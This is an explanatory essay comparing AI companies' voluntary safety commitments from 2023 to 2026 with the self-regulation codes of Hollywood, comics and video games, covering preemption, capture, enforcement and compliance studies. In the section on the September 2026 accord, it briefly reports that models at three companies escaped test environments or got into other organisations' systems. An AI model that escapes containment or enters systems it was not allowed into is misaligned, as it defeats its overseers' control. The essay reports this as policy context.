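# Media self-regulation codes as an analogy for AI companies' voluntary safety commitments

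## What is being compared, and by whom

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have publicly promised to test them for dangers, guard them against theft and, in extreme cases, not release them. Breaking these promises carries no legal penalty in itself. Some commentators liken the promises to the codes that American film studios, comics publishers and video game makers wrote for their own products in the twentieth century, when politicians were threatening to regulate these industries. All three industries practised self-regulation, which means they made and applied their own rules without being legally required to, and all three avoided the federal controls they feared. On this view, AI companies are using the same strategy, though commentators disagree about whether that is good.

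### The media codes

In 1930, the Hollywood studios' trade association, led by Will Hays, wrote the Production Code with Daniel Lord, a Catholic priest. The "Hays Code" restricted nudity, profanity and sympathetic portrayals of crime, among other things. Studios mostly ignored it until 1934, when Catholic groups threatened boycotts. Three business-school professors, Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie, report in *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?* (2021) that the association's reviewing office then began to levy fines of $25,000.

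Comics publishers adopted the Comics Code through their new trade body in October 1954, after a Senate subcommittee held hearings on comics and juvenile delinquency. According to the law professor Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the code banned nudity and explicit violence and required respect for established authority.

In 1968 the film association replaced the Production Code with audience labels, at first G, M, R and X. PG-13 and NC-17 were added in 1984 and 1990, though Cusumano and colleagues list them as if they were original. Game companies adopted the same idea in 1994 because Senator Joseph Lieberman had introduced a bill for a federal ratings commission and warned that he would push it through unless the industry acted. They founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which gives each game submitted to it an age label.

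### The promises of the AI companies

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The law firm Slaughter and May listed the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability followed in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024 (Ayyub and Shakil, *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks*, 2024).

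The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments. The first is "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", which means deliberately attacking a system to find out what harm it could do. The companies agreed to look in particular at weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical equipment, bias, and whether a model can copy itself. They also promised to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They would reward outsiders who report flaws, develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-made sound and images, and publish reports on what their significant new models can and cannot do. The other three promises are looser. The companies would "work toward" sharing information about risks, prioritise research on social harms, and build AI that helps with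 problems such as cancer and climate change.

Promises about particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so on a literal reading, a company whose new model matched its rivals' without surpassing them had promised rather little about it. None of the eight items obliges a company to hold back a model that tests badly. AP, in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), pointed out on the day that the agreement left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Slaughter and May added that the companies already red-teamed their models before release.

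The commitments have no expiry date. The companies intended them to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the administration called them a "bridge to government action". Their status since then has been somewhat unclear. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that Anthropic took them off its website in March 2025, though its co-founder Jack Clark said the company still meant to honour them. In July 2026 Anthropic was still updating a page on how it meets its voluntary commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored the signatories' public conduct and found large differences. The federal government has continued to use voluntary agreements. Fortune's *Washington is keeping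 its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the leading companies agreed to a new voluntary framework for government review of their most advanced models, and that the administration does not plan to publish the text.

The second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came out of a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The British and South Korean governments announced 16 signatories, listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). All seven original White House companies signed, as did Cohere and IBM. The newcomers were Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and xAI from the United States. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the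 UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy database AGORA, commits signatory companies to assess the risks of their frontier models, meaning the most advanced general-purpose ones. Each signatory sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explains how it will keep risks below them and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

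That sentence is much stronger than anything in the White House list, but each company defines its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and may change its approach if it explains the change publicly. By early 2026 Anthropic had removed from its own policy the commitment never to release catastrophically harmful AI, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* (2026). In the UK government release, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul text but added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

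### Four kinds of rule

"AI self-regulation" can refer to two quite different things, and so can "media self-regulation". Much of the confusion in the debate starts there.

A prohibition code lists what a work may not contain. Under the Comics Code, a publisher whose story included nudity had to redraw it or go without the Code's seal of approval. A rating system labels a work by the audience it suits without restricting its content, so a bloody game can still be sold with the ESRB's M for "mature". An AI company's content policy is its set of rules on what its models will and will not produce for users, such as a rule that a chatbot must refuse to write sexual material about children. A voluntary safety commitment concerns how the company tests, secures or withholds a model. The clearest example is the Seoul promise not to deploy.

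Content policies look most like prohibition codes, since both restrict words and pictures, but the match is loose. The big studios shared one Production Code, which one office applied to all of them, whereas each AI company writes its own content policy and can change it whenever it likes. Safety commitments have hardly any counterpart in media history, because they address dangers such as a model copying itself onto other machines, while the Hays Office reviewed scripts for indecency. One critic may complain that a chatbot is as prudish as 1930s Hollywood, while another predicts that promises about testing for bioweapons will be abandoned as the Hays Code was. They are using the same history to talk about different things. Evidence that studios cleaned up their films has some bearing on whether AI companies can police their models' output, but much less on whether a company would shelve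 a model that was very expensive to train.

The White House list also mixes the categories. It includes both watermarks on synthetic images, which are labels for the audience like film ratings, and red-teaming for chemical weapons risks.

### Who draws the comparison

Cusumano and colleagues give the fullest historical treatment, but they write about social media and other digital platforms, not AI. They worry that each platform profits from users' trust while wearing it down for everybody, a "tragedy of the commons", and they ask when companies will restrain themselves before governments step in. Their evidence comes from films and games, broadcast advertising, airline reservation systems and several internet cases, such as eBay's campaign against fraud. They chose cases that looked instructive, and they call the sample "small and exploratory".

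In their telling, film producers dismissed the association's early guidelines as bad for business. What changed their minds was the prospect of federal censorship, more than a hundred bills in forty-four states, and the Catholic boycott. By 1945 the reviewing office oversaw 95% of American films, and between 1934 and 1940 the number of films needing cuts or bans fell by 70%, by the count of New York's censors. For games they cite the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which in 2009 judged the industry's code the strongest of the three entertainment industries it had examined. From the two histories they draw four conditions for success:

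- The public and politicians agreed that the content needed policing.
- The threat of government action hung over the whole industry, so firms answered it as a group.
- The rules did not seriously undermine anyone's business model.
- The industry's own body could punish violators, with fines if necessary.

Self-regulation works best among a small number of similar firms, according to earlier research. Cusumano and colleagues contrast two industries that made rules for themselves after accidents. Nuclear plant operators were few and similar, were backed by a federal regulator, and were reputed to have improved safety through their own institute. The chemical industry was larger and more varied, and its Responsible Care programme mostly failed to deliver substantial environmental improvements. For readers interested in dangerous technology, these industries are arguably closer to AI than anything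 in the film industry's history.

They summarize this as a "zone of self-regulation", where the threat of regulation is credible and the costs of self-regulating are bearable. Without a credible threat, firms see little reason to self-regulate. If the threat is credible but the costs are very high, they would rather lobby or sue. The AI promises differ in how much they cost. Testing and reporting are fairly cheap, and the companies were already doing some of both. Giving up a finished model is expensive, so under this framework we would expect companies to resist it.

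The cases do not fit the scheme neatly. Cusumano and colleagues place the curbs on tobacco advertising inside the zone, but by their own account the voluntary curbs had little effect on who saw the advertisements, and cigarette commercials left American television in 1971 because Congress banned them. They also treat the Production Code and the later ratings as a single success, although the Code kept material off the screen and the ratings allowed it back with a label. A drop in films that censors wanted to cut shows that studios obeyed, but it does not show whether audiences were better off.

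Cusumano applied the lesson to AI two years later, in a single paragraph of a magazine column, *Generative AI as a New Innovation Platform* (2023). He writes that films, games, advertising and airline reservations "effectively combined" regulation, or a credible threat of it, with the companies' own efforts, and that generative AI "will need a similar combination". He counts the July 2023 commitments among the "positive steps", but adds that company promises to regulate themselves are "usually insufficient", especially with new and fast-moving technologies. The column keeps the credible threat from the earlier study but omits the other conditions and the trouble with tobacco. It also uses the speed of the technology as a reason to distrust the companies, whereas the 2021 study used speed and complexity to explain why government could not manage alone. Both points can be true, but someone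 who read only the column would not guess that the history was first assembled to encourage self-regulation.

Dickinson uses the comics episode for nearly the opposite purpose, as a warning against new laws on AI. He sees a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation running from the printing press to ChatGPT, and he classes the reaction to comics as a moral panic, a sociologist's term for exaggerated public alarm. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comics for juvenile crime, senators held hearings, and publishers accepted a code that was voluntary only in name and that stifled their artists for decades. Dickinson wants lawmakers to leave AI mostly to the general law of negligence, fraud and defamation. He thinks ordinary defamation law can deal with, for example, a chatbot's false statement that an Australian mayor went to prison for bribery.

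The comics case fits this argument awkwardly because Congress passed no comics law. The damage that Dickinson describes came from the publishers' own code, adopted under threat, so the episode is at least as much evidence against frightening an industry into self-regulation as against legislating. That weakens the case for voluntary commitments as a mild alternative to law. The parallel also assumes that the fear of AI is groundless, as the fear of comics seems to have been. Dickinson grants that early elevators, another of his examples, were often deadly. Someone who thinks advanced AI is more like those elevators than like horror comics could accept his history and still want AI to be inspected.

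Little has been written directly on the comparison. Besides Cusumano's paragraph and Dickinson's pages on comics, there is a proposal by Frazier to rate AI and a handful of articles by Isackson that invoke the Hays Code. Even critics who argue from history may overlook the media codes. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (2023), Linda Griffin of the software organisation Mozilla dismissed the White House commitments as a "handshake agreement" that companies would probably break, citing the early internet and social media as precedents. Anyone testing the comparison has to work mainly from histories of film, comics and games that were not written with AI in mind.

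## Preemption and capture: why industries write their own rules, and whom the rules favour

Preemption here means adopting rules to keep lawmakers from imposing stricter ones. American lawyers also use the word for the displacement of state law by federal law, and politicians are fighting over this federal preemption in AI policy. Senator Brian Schatz's office has announced a bill to repeal an executive order with which President Trump tried to stop states from regulating AI. Either kind of preemption can happen without the other, but a company may seek both in one negotiation by offering voluntary promises and asking in return for a federal law that overrides the state ones.

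### When a code pays

Preemption explains a code only if three things are true: the threat of a law is credible, the code costs the industry less than the law's expected cost, and lawmakers accept the code as enough.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a law would cost an industry 100 and has a 60% chance of passing, so its expected cost is 60. If the industry adopts a code that costs 15 and cuts the chance of a law to 20%, its expected total cost falls to 35, made up of 15 for the code and 20 for the possible law. If lawmakers ignore the code, the chance stays at 60% and the expected total rises to 75. If the chance of a law is only 10% at the start, doing nothing has an expected cost of 10, so a code costing 15 loses money even if it removes the threat.

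In general, an industry gains from writing a code when the code costs less than the law would, multiplied by how much the code reduces the law's probability. In the first case, the code costs 15, which is less than 100 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 40. Even a weak threat of a law can still produce a code if the code costs little. If the chance of a law is 10%, promises that cost 2 and halve that chance reduce the industry's expected cost from 10 to 7.

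The sum treats the industry as one actor, but it is made up of separate firms. A single firm that stays out saves its share of the 15 and still benefits from the lower risk of a law, so somebody has to keep firms from staying out. That is easier when there are few of them. Piepenburg (2018) notes in *Not Yet Rated* that sixty firms made films in the United States in 1912, but by the 1920s eight companies made 90% of the country's films.

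### How the media codes began

The early film industry faced a credible threat of government censorship, since much of it had already arrived. In 1907 Chicago gave its police chief the power to review films before release. Pennsylvania set up state censorship in 1911, and Ohio and Kansas followed in 1913. Distributors had to pay for the reviews, which gave the censorship boards an income.

The distributor Mutual Film sued over the Ohio law, arguing that the law restrained interstate commerce, violated the free-speech clause of Ohio's constitution and handed legislative power to the censors. The Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915). It called film exhibition "a business, pure and simple, originated and conducted for profit" (quoted in Jacobs 1996, *Comparing Regulatory Models*). After that, the industry could not count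 on the courts to stop other states from censoring films.

A citizens' group in New York City founded the National Board of Censorship in 1909, hoping that lenient private review would prevent government censorship. New York State created its own board anyway in 1921, and the film companies responded by founding the association that Will Hays led. In 1927 Hays sent the studios a list of "Don'ts and Be Carefuls" and said openly that it was meant to "forestall the demand for further censorship" and to work for the repeal of existing laws. Many producers wrote "Return to sender" on the envelope, according to Piepenburg, and in 1929 they submitted only 21% of scripts for review. By the end of that year, censors had ordered a record number of cuts, President Hoover was considering antitrust action, and censorship bills were before Congress and state legislatures. The Production Code followed in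 1930.

The threat of law therefore explains fairly well why the studios adopted a code, but less well why they started to obey it in 1934, since the legal threat was by then several years old. The new development was the Catholic Legion of Decency, whose "condemned" rating kept Catholics away from a film and, in Jacobs's account, doomed it financially. Counting a boycott as another outside punishment with an expected cost would stretch the preemption argument to cover this, but the argument would no longer be about legislatures. Someone who applies it to AI then has to ask who could organize a comparable boycott of AI companies.

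Lawmakers' acceptance was also patchy. The United States never got a federal film censor, but state boards kept censoring films. Cusumano and colleagues show the Code's success with figures from New York's censors, who were evidently still at work in 1940. State censorship collapsed only after the Supreme Court gave films free-speech protection in 1952.

Acceptance is easier to see with comics. The Senate subcommittee held its hearings in April and June 1954. The best-remembered witness was William Gaines, the publisher of EC Comics, who defended a cover showing a severed head as being in good taste for a horror comic. In its report the following year, with the publishers' code in place, the subcommittee rejected government censorship and left the industry to clean up its comics. It is less clear whether a federal law was ever likely. The senators relied mainly on publicity, and states and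 cities posed the more realistic legal threat. New York restricted the sale of horror comics to minors in 1955, despite the code.

Video games fit the argument best. In December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held a hearing on violent games such as *Mortal Kombat*. Sega was already putting its own age ratings on games, while Nintendo preferred to remove the gore, and executives from the two companies attacked each other at the hearing. Lieberman's ratings bill gave them a reason to cooperate. By the summer of 1994 the industry had a plan for a common rating system, and Congress dropped the bill. Age labels were also a lighter burden on the industry than the other two codes.

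### Promises that a government asked for

The 2023 White House commitments fit this pattern badly. Hays was trying to keep lawmakers away, whereas the Biden administration sought the AI companies' promises itself and described them as a bridge to regulation, so it had already said they would not be enough. A company could still have had selfish reasons to sign, since the promises required little of it and refusing a president is awkward.

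Congress then passed no general law on AI safety, and in January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. The companies ended up with roughly as little federal regulation as successful preemption would have given them, but the change of president explains this better than their promises do. California, however, passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, much as many of them had promised to do in Seoul. A voluntary promise can thus raise the chance of a law by giving legislators a first draft.

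By September 2026 some companies were asking for regulation, but politicians were not providing it. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington". OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts the White House commitments among the existing "building blocks" of a federal safety regime. That would be odd if the commitments were meant to make such a regime unnecessary.

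Executives who call for regulation may mean what they say. They may also want one federal law in place of many state ones. If the state laws together cost an industry 100, and a federal law that displaces them costs 30, the industry gains by asking for the federal law. Calling for a law also carries little risk when nobody is about to pass it. The public record does not show which motive dominates, and it probably differs between companies. In any of these cases, it is too simple to say that firms make promises just to keep the law away.

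### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Three of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the accord as Washington formally adopting industry self-regulation in response to these failures.

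The fullest account of the terms comes from Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the danger that a model hacks into other systems.
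2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees to it that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the deal "morally binding" and that the government announced no means of enforcing it. When reporters asked why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

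On the same day, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a stricter bill. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Senator Ted Cruz objected, which was enough to stop the bill because unanimous consent fails if even one senator objects.

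The evidence that the accord killed the bill is weak. Cruz objected before the White House had published the accord's text. He argued that the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and that federal standards must also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He also said he was working on his own catastrophic-risk bill. Because one senator's objection is enough to defeat a request for unanimous consent, we can infer little from the episode about the odds of a law passing in an ordinary vote.

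House Speaker Mike Johnson's response is better evidence that politicians accepted the accord as a substitute for law. When asked about regulation, he did not commit to any legislation and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles". Trump's adviser David Sacks likewise welcomed the companies' "accepting responsibility". But Johnson and Trump were already reluctant to legislate, so it is unclear how much the accord reduced the chance of a federal law. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called the accord only "a start".

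In terms of the worked example, this looks like a weak threat and an undemanding code. The companies mostly get to fill in the details that determine how demanding it is. The former federal communications regulator Tom Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that they remain free to decide how far their own oversight should reach. The terms support his objection, because the auditor checks whether a company's controls work, but the company chooses both the controls and the auditor. A company with modest controls that function perfectly could get a clean report.

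In December the companies added dates. By 31 December 2026 each was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each was to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, in the words of the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies would also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The dates are an improvement because they make it possible to catch a company that does nothing at all. They don't answer Wheeler's objection, because the companies still decide what the standards contain.

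### Film ratings as an alternative to state laws

Kevin Frazier's proposal, published by ProMarket, a website of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, starts from the state laws that Cruz complained about. Illinois has banned some kinds of AI therapy, and California's legislature has tried to require children's chatbot companions to be factually accurate. Frazier argues that if two states adopted such a rule, they might well disagree about the accurate answer to a child's question on faith or sexual identity, and a company would have to build a version for each state. A large firm can absorb that cost, but the average startup, which by his figure spends $55,000 a month, may not be able to.

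His alternative is a voluntary rating system modelled on the one for films. Developers would submit their products to an outside evaluator and receive a label such as "child-safe" or "mental-health appropriate". Frazier anticipates that this could decay into what he calls "certification theater", and he proposes safeguards:

- The rating body publishes its criteria, updates them regularly, and lets independent auditors, researchers and consumer advocates review them.
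- State attorneys general use existing consumer-protection law against companies that falsify or misrepresent a rating, and they keep watch on the rating body itself.
- A council of large and small developers, state regulators, academics and consumer and civil-society groups governs the body, with members serving short, staggered terms.

For the council he points to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and divides votes equally between business, environmental and social interests.

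The safeguards are sensible, but film ratings are weak evidence for them, because the film industry had almost none of them. Frazier credits the ratings' success to public accountability and the studios' concern for their reputations, and denies that government coercion played a part. In Jacobs's account, however, state and local governments were trying to create their own rating systems in the mid-1960s, courts struck down the early attempts, and the industry then moved quickly to introduce its scheme in 1968.

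The proposal also has a gap on preemption, because a rating would not override state law. A chatbot rated "mental-health appropriate" would still be illegal in Illinois if it offered the kind of therapy that the state has banned. Frazier says that ratings would complement regulation, but he also offers them as an alternative to the patchwork of state laws, which they can be only if states hold back or Congress makes them. States might not hold back. New York set up a censorship board in 1921 even though a private one already existed.

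### Whom the rules favour

Capture means bending rules, or the body that applies them, to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. It is easy to confuse with ordinary self-interest. A studio that accepts a code because a law would be worse is acting selfishly, but the code may still restrain it as promised. To show capture, a critic needs further evidence, such as a rule that burdens rivals without serving its stated purpose, or a body that treats similar cases differently depending on who brings them.

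The usual example from comics is EC Comics, which published *Tales from the Crypt*, *The Vault of Horror* and *The Haunt of Fear*. EC's competitors ran the association that adopted the 1954 code, which banned the words "horror" and "terror" from titles and vampires, ghouls and zombies from stories. EC dropped its horror and crime titles and tried tamer ones, but within about two years it had given up comic books for the magazine *Mad*, which the code did not cover.

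A sincere code would also have hurt EC, because horror and crime comics were what had upset the senators and the public. So the harm to EC doesn't show that its rivals used the code to get rid of a competitor, though it certainly looks that way and some of them must have been glad. How the code office applied the rules is more revealing. In 1956 it objected to an EC science-fiction story because the hero, an astronaut, turned out to be black. Nothing in the code forbade this, and EC printed the story after Gaines threatened to make the dispute public. The incident shows that a private censor can be arbitrary and prejudiced, but it is not much evidence that the censor was working for EC's rivals.

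The complaints about film ratings come closer to describing capture. Stephen Farber, who spent six months on the ratings board and published a book about it in 1972, objected that the raters worked for an association that the major studios funded. In Jacobs's summary, Farber thought the association's main aim was to avoid a revolt by the studios, because a studio that felt badly treated could leave and release its films unrated.

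Independent filmmakers say the ratings board gives them worse service than it gives the major studios. In the 2006 documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated*, Matt Stone recalled that the board gave the independent comedy *Orgazmo* an NC-17, which bars anyone under 18, and would not say which scenes to cut. When Stone and Trey Parker later made the *South Park* film for Paramount, a major studio, the board sent detailed notes and the film got an R. Comparing similar cases is the right way to test the complaint, but this is one filmmaker's account of two films. Ratings matter commercially. Piepenburg cites figures showing that films rated G, PG or PG-13 took $67 million on average between 2000 and 2011, against $34 million for films rated R or NC-17, though part of that gap surely reflects the kinds of film that get each rating.

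Critics of AI rules similarly charge that large companies help to write requirements that only large companies can afford. Frazier makes this charge against state laws, which he says protect incumbents with legal departments. It applies less obviously to the 2026 accord. An external auditor and a board committee would be a heavy burden for a startup, but the accord binds only its signatories and concerns frontier models, which few startups train. The danger would arise if Congress later copied the arrangement into a law for all companies. Senator Thom Tillis has suggested convening the industry to find out what "self-imposed regs they think they can operate within". If legislators start from what today's leading companies find comfortable, capture could happen without anybody intending it.

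Defenders of the rules can reasonably reply that regulators need the companies' help because the companies understand the systems best. Trump made a version of this point when he said that the models were too complex for outsiders to get into easily. Lawmakers can also spare small firms by writing thresholds into the rules. California's 2025 law reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which makes it hard to argue that the law favours the largest companies.

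The reply is weaker when outsiders cannot see the rules, as with the unpublished review framework of August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended the White House meeting about it, and Fortune reported that smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy. A small company can't prepare for requirements it isn't allowed to read, and outsiders can't check whether those requirements favour the companies that attended.

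## Enforcement and erosion: what made the codes bind, and how they lost force

The Hollywood studios adopted the Production Code in 1930 but obeyed it reliably only from 1934, when the consequences for a film that broke the rules had changed, although the code's wording hardly had. The media codes bound firms when gatekeepers refused uncertified work. These were businesses, such as theatre chains and wholesalers, that could keep a product from its market. The codes lost force when producers found another way to reach the public.

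### The seal and the theatres

At first the studios routinely sent their scripts to the film association's reviewers. The film historian Richard Maltby's *The Production Code and the Hays Office* reports that cooperation became patchy within months, and that by October 1930 Warner Bros. was sending neither scripts nor finished films. The association made submission compulsory in 1931, but a studio that disliked a ruling could appeal to a jury of fellow producers. In December 1932 such a jury excused *A Farewell to Arms* because of the quality of the novel it was based on.

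In June 1934 the association replaced this arrangement with a stricter one:

1. The studio sent its script to the new Production Code Administration under Joseph Breen, a Catholic campaigner. Breen's comments at this stage were only advice.
2. The studio submitted the finished film before the laboratory made prints, and Breen's office replied in writing whether it broke the Code and where.
3. If it did, the studio had to make the changes or appeal to the association's board. The producers' jury no longer existed.
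4. A film that passed received a certificate, or seal, which appeared on every print. The member companies agreed not to release any film without one.

David P. Hayes's online edition, *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)*, reproduces the submission rules. The big theatre chains, most of which the studios owned, also agreed not to show films that lacked the Code's seal, according to Today in Civil Liberties History.

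The association also adopted a $25,000 fine, which became the most quoted penalty in the Code's history but did little to enforce the Code. Cusumano and colleagues write that the reviewing office levied the fine, while Maltby calls it "window dressing". Nobody ever tried to collect it, and trying would probably have broken antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrain trade together.

The studios' hold on theatres did much more to make the code bind. The five largest studios had interests in only about 17% of American theatres in 1945, according to the Supreme Court opinion excerpted by Digital History, but those theatres paid 45% of the film rental that the eight companies in the case collected. In cities of more than 100,000 people, at least 70% of first-run theatres, which showed new films first, had ties to the five studios, and 38 of those 92 cities had no independent first-run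 theatre. A film without a seal could still be shown somewhere, but not in the most lucrative theatres.

Maltby also cautions against making too much of 1934, because Breen had won over most of the studios by March, before the seal existed, and the industry later exaggerated the crisis to look thoroughly reformed. The Catholic boycott hit hardest in Philadelphia, where Warner owned many theatres and receipts reportedly fell by 40%. It is hard to say how much of the studios' obedience came from the seal and how much from fear of more boycotts.

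### Wholesalers, shops and test shoppers

Comics publishers sent their pages to the code office before printing, and approved issues carried a stamp on the cover. The wholesalers who supplied newsstands also handled ordinary magazines and did not want trouble with local campaigners, so many refused unstamped comics. William Gaines of EC Comics got bundles back unopened. Yet Dell, the largest publisher, never joined the code, and wholesalers went on carrying its Disney titles, apparently because they cared more about angry parents than about the stamp.

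The ESRB enforces its game ratings through contracts with publishers. A publisher that submits a game agrees to disclose its content, and the board can order new labels or impose fines of up to $1 million for the worst concealment. Console makers do not license unrated games, and most large American retailers do not stock them. After players found a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* in 2005, the ESRB changed the game's rating from M to Adults Only, the big chains removed it from their shelves, and its publisher, Take-Two, cut its sales forecast.

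The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) checked whether shops and theatres respected the labels. Its contractors sent unaccompanied children aged 13 to 16 to try to buy M-rated games and R-rated films. The table gives the share who succeeded in selected rounds.

| Survey | M-rated game | R-rated cinema ticket | R-rated DVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% | 46% | not tested |
| 2003 | 69% | 36% | 81% |
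| 2006 | 42% | 39% | 71% |
| 2008 | 20% | 35% | 47% |
| 2010–11 | 13% | 33% | 38% |
| 2012 | 13% | 24% | 30% |

Game shops went from selling to nearly every child to refusing most of them, with no federal law requiring it. The commission's surveys probably helped, since it published the results and the chains knew it would survey them again. But the figures only measure refusals at the counter, not whether the ratings were right or what teenagers downloaded at home.

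### How the film and comics codes lost force

In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against the studios in *United States v. Paramount Pictures*, an antitrust case. The ABA Journal's *May 3, 1948* explains that the Court sent the question of whether the studios had to sell their theatres back to a lower court, which then ordered the sale. RKO and Paramount settled early, while MGM held out until 1955. *Chapitre VII. Crise du dispositif (1948-1968)*, from a French history of Hollywood censorship, argues that Breen's power had depended on control of access to the market. Once theatre owners could choose their own films, independent and foreign productions could move beyond specialist cinemas.

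Four years later, in *Burstyn v. Wilson*, the Court held that the First Amendment protects films, after New York had banned Roberto Rossellini's *The Miracle* as sacrilegious. The ruling applied only to state censors, but it also made the private Code less useful to the studios. They had put up with Breen partly because he saved them from cuts by the state boards, and after 1952 the courts almost always ruled against those boards.

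United Artists released Otto Preminger's comedy *The Moon Is Blue* without a seal in 1953, and it made money. In 1955 the company released his film about a heroin addict, *The Man with the Golden Arm*, also without a seal. *The Decline of the Code* also lists television, foreign films and looser public attitudes as reasons the code weakened. Weekly ticket sales fell from 90 million in 1946 to 40 million in 1960, which gave studios a reason to defy the code, as the court rulings had made possible, and offer what television could not.

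The comics code lost force in the same way, but more slowly. From the 1970s, specialist shops ordered through distributors that bypassed the newsstand wholesalers, and neither the shops nor their customers cared about the code's stamp. Marvel left the code in 2001. DC and Archie, the last major publishers still in it, left in January 2011. By then the code office seems to have stopped reviewing comics.

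### Revision or erosion?

Erosion is the loss of a code's force, through weaker wording, weaker application or the departure of members. A code can change without eroding. Until December 1956 the Production Code forbade any portrayal of sexual relationships between black and white people, and nobody should count the end of that rule as erosion. Other changes are harder to classify. The Code banned stories about the drug trade, relaxed the ban in 1946, restored it in 1951 and then, a year after Preminger's film, allowed such stories under six conditions. To distinguish erosion from honest revision, it helps to ask whether the rule changed because people had learned something about the harm or because competitors were ignoring the rule, and whether the new version still forbids anything that firms want to do.

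The drug rule of 1956 is mixed evidence that the code was losing force. It followed a successful act of defiance, but it still kept a good deal off the screen. MGM's release of *Blow-Up* in 1966 is clearer evidence. The association refused the film a seal, so MGM released it through a subsidiary that was not a member. The rule against releasing films without a seal stayed on paper, but it no longer bound members that owned a company outside the association.

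### How AI companies have kept their promises

New York's censors counted the cuts they made to films, independently of Hollywood. Nobody has a comparable count for the White House commitments. The best substitute is a study by Wang and colleagues, which split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and scored 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on about 76% of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

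The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did best on watermarking, averaging 92%, partly because those that don't generate sound or images got the points automatically. The eight that do generate them averaged 84%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. The second-lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. That result is harder to excuse, because companies have to publicize such rewards for them to work.

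A company may have scored low because it broke a commitment or because it published nothing about it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights from theft. Some of the companies that scored zero on model weights hardly develop models. High scores can also mislead. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although its encrypted messaging makes abuse harder to detect. The study also cannot show that the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because it does not measure what the companies would have done without them.

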